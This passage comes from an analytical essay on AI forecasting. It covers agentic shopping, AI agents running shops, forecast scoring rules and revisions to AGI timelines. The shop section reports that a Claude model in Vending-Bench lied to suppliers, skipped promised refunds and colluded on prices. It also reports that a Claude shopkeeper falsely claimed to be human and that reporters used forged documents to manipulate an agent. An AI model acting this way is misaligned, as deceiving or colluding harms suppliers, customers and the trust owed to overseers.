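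Some people may never want to buy through agents. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, argues that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", because people enjoy it. Paying online is also already easy, and most of the effort goes into choosing. Agents' larger orders fit this explanation, because comparing flights and hotels takes much longer than reordering shampoo. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, says customers seem to be coming back. During the Black Friday weekend, 41% of people buying through agents on Stripe were first-time users, so 59% had done it before. But this doesn't show how many of September's users had stopped buying through agents.

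Retailers' restrictions are the easiest explanation to observe. Amazon blocks outside agents, and Muse users who try to buy there see a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Mousicos adds that users have had trouble at sites including eBay, Delta and Pizza Hut. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket.

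Amazon and Walmart have good commercial reasons to do this, because a retailer that lets an outside agent choose and pay loses the chance to show the shopper advertisements and other products. Shopify, which earns money when its merchants sell more, did the opposite and opened all its shops' checkouts to browser agents without asking the merchants to turn anything on.

Amazon's block is important but can't explain most of the low share. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were on Amazon. If agents placed none of those orders, and shoppers would use agents on Amazon as often as elsewhere, removing the block would multiply agents' orders by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.597), or about 2.5. That would raise 0.4% to 1%, and one order in 6,150 to about one in 2,500. The effect could be larger if people avoid agents that can't use their favourite shop, or smaller if they like Amazon because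 it is already so quick to use.

Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, Shopify opened its checkouts on the 28th and OpenAI announced its own personal agents on the 29th. Because these events were so close together, we can't use their timing to tell whether a later rise in orders is due to better agents, more permission or more advertising.

Records of failed purchases would be much more useful. Suppose an AI company followed 1,000 requests to buy something and found that the agent made a mistake in 300, the shop blocked it in 200, the shopper rejected the final order in 250 and the purchase succeeded in 250. Ending the blocks could then add at most 200 purchases. A better agent could add as many as 300, and perhaps more, since some shoppers presumably rejected orders because the agent had chosen badly.

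Such records would miss the people who never asked because they didn't trust the agent. To measure that, an AI company could offer a randomly chosen half of its users a full refund for any mistaken purchase. If those users bought much more through the agent than the other half, fear of losing money was an important obstacle. A retailer could also open its checkout to agents in randomly chosen regions. If neither change had much effect and failed attempts were rare, the most likely explanation would be that few people mind doing their own shopping.

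### Payments between agents

Agents can also pay one another, for instance a fraction of a cent for a piece of data. Some of these payments use digital currencies whose transactions anyone can count, so the press reports large totals. These totals can include payments that bought nothing, because one person can own both agents and send the same money back and forth, which traders call wash trading. A program that sends one cent from one account to another and back a million times creates two million payments and $20,000 of apparent sales. People have a reason to do this when a high count raises the price of a digital token or qualifies them for a reward.

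A reliable count of payments between agents would have to identify who controls each account, leave out payments between accounts with the same owner, and require some evidence that the buyer received something. Until someone publishes such a count, forecasters shouldn't use the number of payments to settle a prediction.

### Agents that run a shop

Running a shop is harder for an agent than buying from one, because it has to set prices, keep stock and deal with people who want a bargain, for weeks at a time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, started with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model a vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find products, email suppliers, set prices and restock the machine.

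Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the same task. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Models typically went wrong after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. These breakdowns had little connection with when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

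The second version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average balance of $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 made roughly $7,500 in profit, or 12% of that. It earned part of this by lying to suppliers and promising refunds that it never paid. In a version with competitors, it also arranged with them to keep prices high. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it may have detected that the customers weren't real. A prediction about an agent's profits should still require the agent to earn them legally.

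Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested an agent in a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some shelves in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It searched for products, talked to customers on the office's messaging system and set prices, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to just under $800.

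Most of the mistakes were commercial. Someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes at employees' request and sold them at a loss. It gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For about a day it also claimed to be a person, and told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run the business.

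The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper agent follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper also considered a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

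A version in the offices of *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Reporters talked it into giving its stock away, partly by forging documents from an invented board meeting, and it lost hundreds of dollars. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The journalists were trying to break it, which most customers wouldn't do, but a real business can't choose its customers, and a single dishonest one can cause a large loss. A shop that earns $1 on each snack would have to sell 500 snacks to make up for giving away one $500 console.

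Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, where an agent called Luna chose the stock and hired human staff. In a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. During the café's first weeks, the Associated Press reported sales of about $5,700 and a budget that had fallen from over $21,000 to under $5,000, largely because of set-up costs.

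Those sales are weak evidence of whether the café can make a profit, and some of its early customers presumably came because an AI was running it. A fair test would run for at least a year, after the novelty had worn off. It would count wages, rent, the cost of the AI and every hour that Andon Labs' staff spent fixing mistakes. It would also compare the result with similar cafés run by people, many of which also lose money in their first year.

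## Scoring the predictions and revising the forecast

A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was accurate. In *How to measure the accuracy of forecasts*, Cohen (2016) gives the example of a "30% chance of rain" forecast, which could be accurate whether or not it rains. Forecasters therefore score each prediction by how close its probability came to the outcome, then average the scores over many predictions.

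### Scoring a yes-or-no event

The two most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and lower is better for both. In the Brier score, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, so the forecast scores:

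Brier: (0.07 − 1)² = 0.865

log: −ln 0.07 = 2.66

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69 whatever happens, so this was a very bad result. But a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about one such miss in every 14 forecasts of 7%. The other 13 would score only 0.005 and 0.07 each.

The Brier and log scores differ most when an event that seemed nearly impossible happens. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% then get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998) but quite different log scores (4.6 and 6.9). The log score is therefore better for judging small probabilities that people might act on, such as a 1% chance of AGI next year, but a single forecast of 0% gets an infinite log score if the event happens.

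Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Without the squares, a person who believed 7% would do best by reporting 0%.

### Scoring a date or a quantity

For a date, a forecaster usually gives several quantiles, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Quantile loss scores each of them. If *x* is the forecast for the quantile at level τ (0.5 for the median) and *y* is the outcome:

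loss = τ × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome is later than the forecast

loss = (1 − τ) × (*x* − *y*) if it is earlier

The August forecasts for Automated Coder show how this works. Kokotajlo's three dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland and colleagues give Lifland's as June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If Automated Coder arrives in January 2028, that is 42.75 years before Lifland's 90% date, which costs 0.1 × 42.75 = 4.3. Adding up all three losses gives:

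| | Arrives January 2028 | Arrives January 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.4 | 16.2 |
| Lifland | 5.3 | 9.3 |

Lifland's wide interval lowers his score if the milestone comes early and limits the penalty if it comes late. For quantities that grow by doubling, such as time horizons or revenue, the scorer should take logarithms first, or the largest numbers will dominate the average.

A scorer can calculate quantile loss only after the event has happened. Until then, the scorer can turn the distribution into yes-or-no questions, such as whether Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2027, and give each one a Brier score. If developers deliberately slowed down, these forecasts would be impossible to score.

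### What counts as a good score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be rainy.

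Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. On ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A forecaster with a worse score of 0.15 on harder questions could be more skilled than either, so scorers should compare forecasters on the same questions.

Even then, small differences can be due to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time.

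Comparing forecasts with a simple rule is also useful. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about several global threats, and 38 of the 172 questions have since settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

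### The record on AI

The table compares forecasts with outcomes. Epoch AI analysed the survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The LEAP figures come from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Another forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), which only 15 people answered.

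| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Metaculus | FrontierMath score of 65.7% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel | FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 (most panelists were lower) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP groups | 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
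| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| 421 survey respondents | Revenue of $16 billion a year for three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
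| *AI 2027* | Revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| 421 survey respondents | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.6% |
| State of AI Report | A major retailer reports over 5% of online sales from agentic checkout within a year | No retailer known to have done so |

Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026, before the 2026 question settled. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, because 42% of the problems had contained errors (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Some of the rise to 94% may therefore come from better marking. But models had already passed Todd's forecast of 32% on the old version by the end of 2025, a year before the deadline, so the forecast was clearly too low.

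The LEAP groups' error on the time horizon is easier to explain. When the survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts predicted 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run figure. At the more recent doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours, which seemed on track in October.

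The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026 and would reach eight in about six months at the fast rate or ten months at the slow one. Unless the trend slows sharply, these forecasts are years too late.

In mathematics, nearly everyone expected slower progress than actually occurred. Late in 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That was a much better forecast than a median of 2054, but it still left a 40% chance that it would happen after 2040 or not at all. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

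### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, graded them in August with help from two AI models:

| | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
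| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Unclear |

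If the scorer counts the mathematics paper as done but not the party or the short film, the average Brier score is 0.22. If the party and the film are also done by December, it falls to 0.10. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses only 80% and 20% should expect 0.16, so ten questions are too few to show whether Cotra was too cautious.

The August score depends heavily on one disputed grade. AI agents had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves. If the paper doesn't count, the score improves from 0.22 to 0.16. Cotra felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

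Cotra forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 20% and 80% quantiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called 24 hours no longer very plausible and guessed over 100. She also doubted that her colleagues could make new tasks hard enough to measure a time horizon that long. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues likewise describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

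If the roughly 40-hour horizon reported from that update is comparable, January's forecast was 0.7 doublings too low, and March's is at least 1.3 doublings too high so far. The revision may have overreacted to one noisy measurement. But the year isn't over and the tasks have changed, so a scorer could reasonably void the question. It would be better to name the version of the test in January and say what happens to the question if METR replaces that version.

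### Scenarios, annual lists and company leaders

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario, where 100% means that events are keeping up. Averaging the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. Coding time horizons were advancing at 66% of the pace shown in a published graph, but the graph's curve was faulty, and they were advancing at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario.

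The State of AI Report (2026) marked two of its ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Of all 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A list of safe predictions would score better but be less informative. Because the predictions have no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

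The editors also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match an image-recognition score of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The State of AI Report counts this as right, although the model it cites scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The editors think their misses were more often errors of timing than of direction. For example, they expected access to Asian chipmakers to become part of the US-China trade war by 2019, but this didn't happen until 2022.

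AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions by prominent people. The misses include Altman's claim about agents joining the workforce in 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) also found in January that none of these three predictions had come true.

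The verdict on Altman does not account for the "may" in his sentence. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI in 2025 would work more like an employee, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage "fairly accurate". They had in mind coding agents whose work people can check, which fits the looser of the two readings of Altman's claim. Todd found that leaders' six-month forecasts took six to 18 months to come true. Such forecasts can still score poorly at the deadline, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss.

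### Is there a pattern?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI's abilities will grow, and judge its wider economic effects about right or expect them too soon, though the record only partly supports this.

The forecasts for 2025 were wrong in both directions. On the five benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast was close on two, too low on two and too high on one. Metaculus and *AI 2027* also predicted faster gains than occurred. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, when the real figure was only two or three. The consistent underestimates come mostly from broader panels and from forecasts for 2026. Todd explains that he often chose a number halfway between the two trends because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster one would last.

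Revenue is an exception to the economic half of the pattern, because even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated it. Changes that depend on large institutions or most of the population have been slower. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, but simply predicting no change would have been right too.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also makes them look more biased toward slow progress than they are. If a question asks whether an event will happen by 2030, a forecast can look too slow in 2026 because the event has already happened, but it can't look too fast until the deadline passes. Even if a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, there is a 77% chance that at least one will happen. An early review would count only the events that had happened, all of which would look like mistakes. Scorers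 can avoid this bias by waiting until the deadline and including every question. The longer they have to wait, though, the fewer questions they can use. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had settled unambiguously by mid-2023.

Cotra picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and thinks this makes them easier for AI. Benchmarks have the same bias, so a forecasting record based on them is weaker evidence about how AI will do at messy work.

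**Correlated outcomes** make the evidence look much stronger than it is. In the 2022 tournament, these were the probabilities that people gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four outcomes together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If they count as a single test, a fairer figure is the typical ratio for one outcome, which is only 2.8, the fourth root of 65. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology. Across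 all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

### How far a miss should move an AGI date

A good score on near-term predictions isn't enough reason to adopt a forecaster's AGI timeline. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The tournament's next real test on AGI comes in 2030, when a question about whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists will resolve. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

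A failed prediction should change a forecast most when it contradicts a reason for that forecast. Todd had expected slower progress because there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That reason became much weaker once AI solved hundreds of open problems, so the result should change Todd's AGI date more than it changes the date of someone who had always thought mathematics would be easy for AI. The failed prediction about retailers should barely change anyone's date, because it could have failed because shops block agents and shoppers don't trust them.

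The size of the change to the forecast depends on whether AI is only ahead of the predictions or also improving faster than predicted. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI at the end of 2040, 14 years away. She thinks AI will take four years to master software and AI research, then ten to learn other professions, where data are scarce. She assumes a seven-month doubling time.

If AI reaches a level eight months early but then improves at the old rate, her AGI date becomes at most eight months earlier. If the doubling time has permanently fallen to 4.3 months, the four years shrink to about two and a half, and the date moves to mid-2039. If she isn't sure that the faster rate will last, she should move the date by less than that. Applying the faster rate to all 14 years would give mid-2035, but METR's software tasks provide no evidence that the last ten years will go faster.

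Lifland and Kokotajlo applied one pace to a whole scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would progress from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become 32 to 51 months, which gives late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Without that adjustment, a pace of 90% gives March 2027 to April 2028. This method suits people who think the measured quantities drive the whole process, and they should also use it when results are disappointing.

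Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported his revised forecast of autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved his dates back toward the present. Changing direction isn't a fault in itself, but a forecaster whose date moves with every new model is probably giving single results too much weight.

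Cotra didn't automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes after grading her predictions in August. In January she had given nearly full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of the year. She noted that she had chosen easy tasks and that people she respected had thought her January forecasts too bold. Playing *Pokémon* well is weak evidence that an AI can run a research programme, and the wedding task, which needed the most reliability and judgement, was still far off.

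### Why forecasters disagreed in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest revisions of the year, with Lifland and colleagues moving their forecast to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year.

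In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI already speeds up that research more than Davidson expected and is improving faster than expected. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without additional computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later argued that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. METR studied AI research, and many people who expect AGI late already accept that AI may automate that work. They doubt the next step, from Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field, because it may require data from outside AI research.

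Suppose two people accept the same evidence and both raise the chance of Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 from 10% to 60%. One thinks that, if it arrives in time, there is a 60% chance that AI will also match top experts in everything by then. The other puts that chance at 10%. The first person's overall forecast that AI will match top experts in everything by the end of 2027 rises from 6% to 36%, and the second's from 1% to 6%. Both forecasts increase sixfold, but the second person still thinks the event very unlikely.

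Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use computing power separately from training. If AI accounts for only 40% of the twofold acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution falls from 1.74 to 2^0.4, or 1.32. That is close to the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so most of the surprise would disappear. Progress would still be fast, but it would depend more on how long companies can keep buying computers.

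Naam gives another reason to revise less. The 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. This slower growth is weak evidence against the speed-up at Anthropic, because it comes from a different company and 80% horizons are sensitive to impossible tasks. It is a better reason to doubt that agents will soon do most office work.

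Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. Until they find the cause, their new dates deserve less confidence than dates from a model that had succeeded. Tadepalli's position also has a weakness, because people who hold it could dismiss almost any progress in AI research by pointing to a shortage of data in other fields. They should name a result outside software and mathematics that would change their minds, such as agents reaching 90% on the Remote Labor Index in 2027.

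The next large test comes at the end of 2027, the deadline in Lifland and colleagues' forecast of AI able to automate all white-collar work. The top of their range gives a 65% chance that such AI will arrive by then, whereas a sceptic might give 5%. Its arrival would be 13 times as likely under the 65% forecast as under the sceptic's, but its absence would be only 2.7 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under theirs. Arrival would therefore resolve much of the disagreement, while absence would leave much of it open. The milestone still has no judge, so the two sides would have to agree on one before the deadline.
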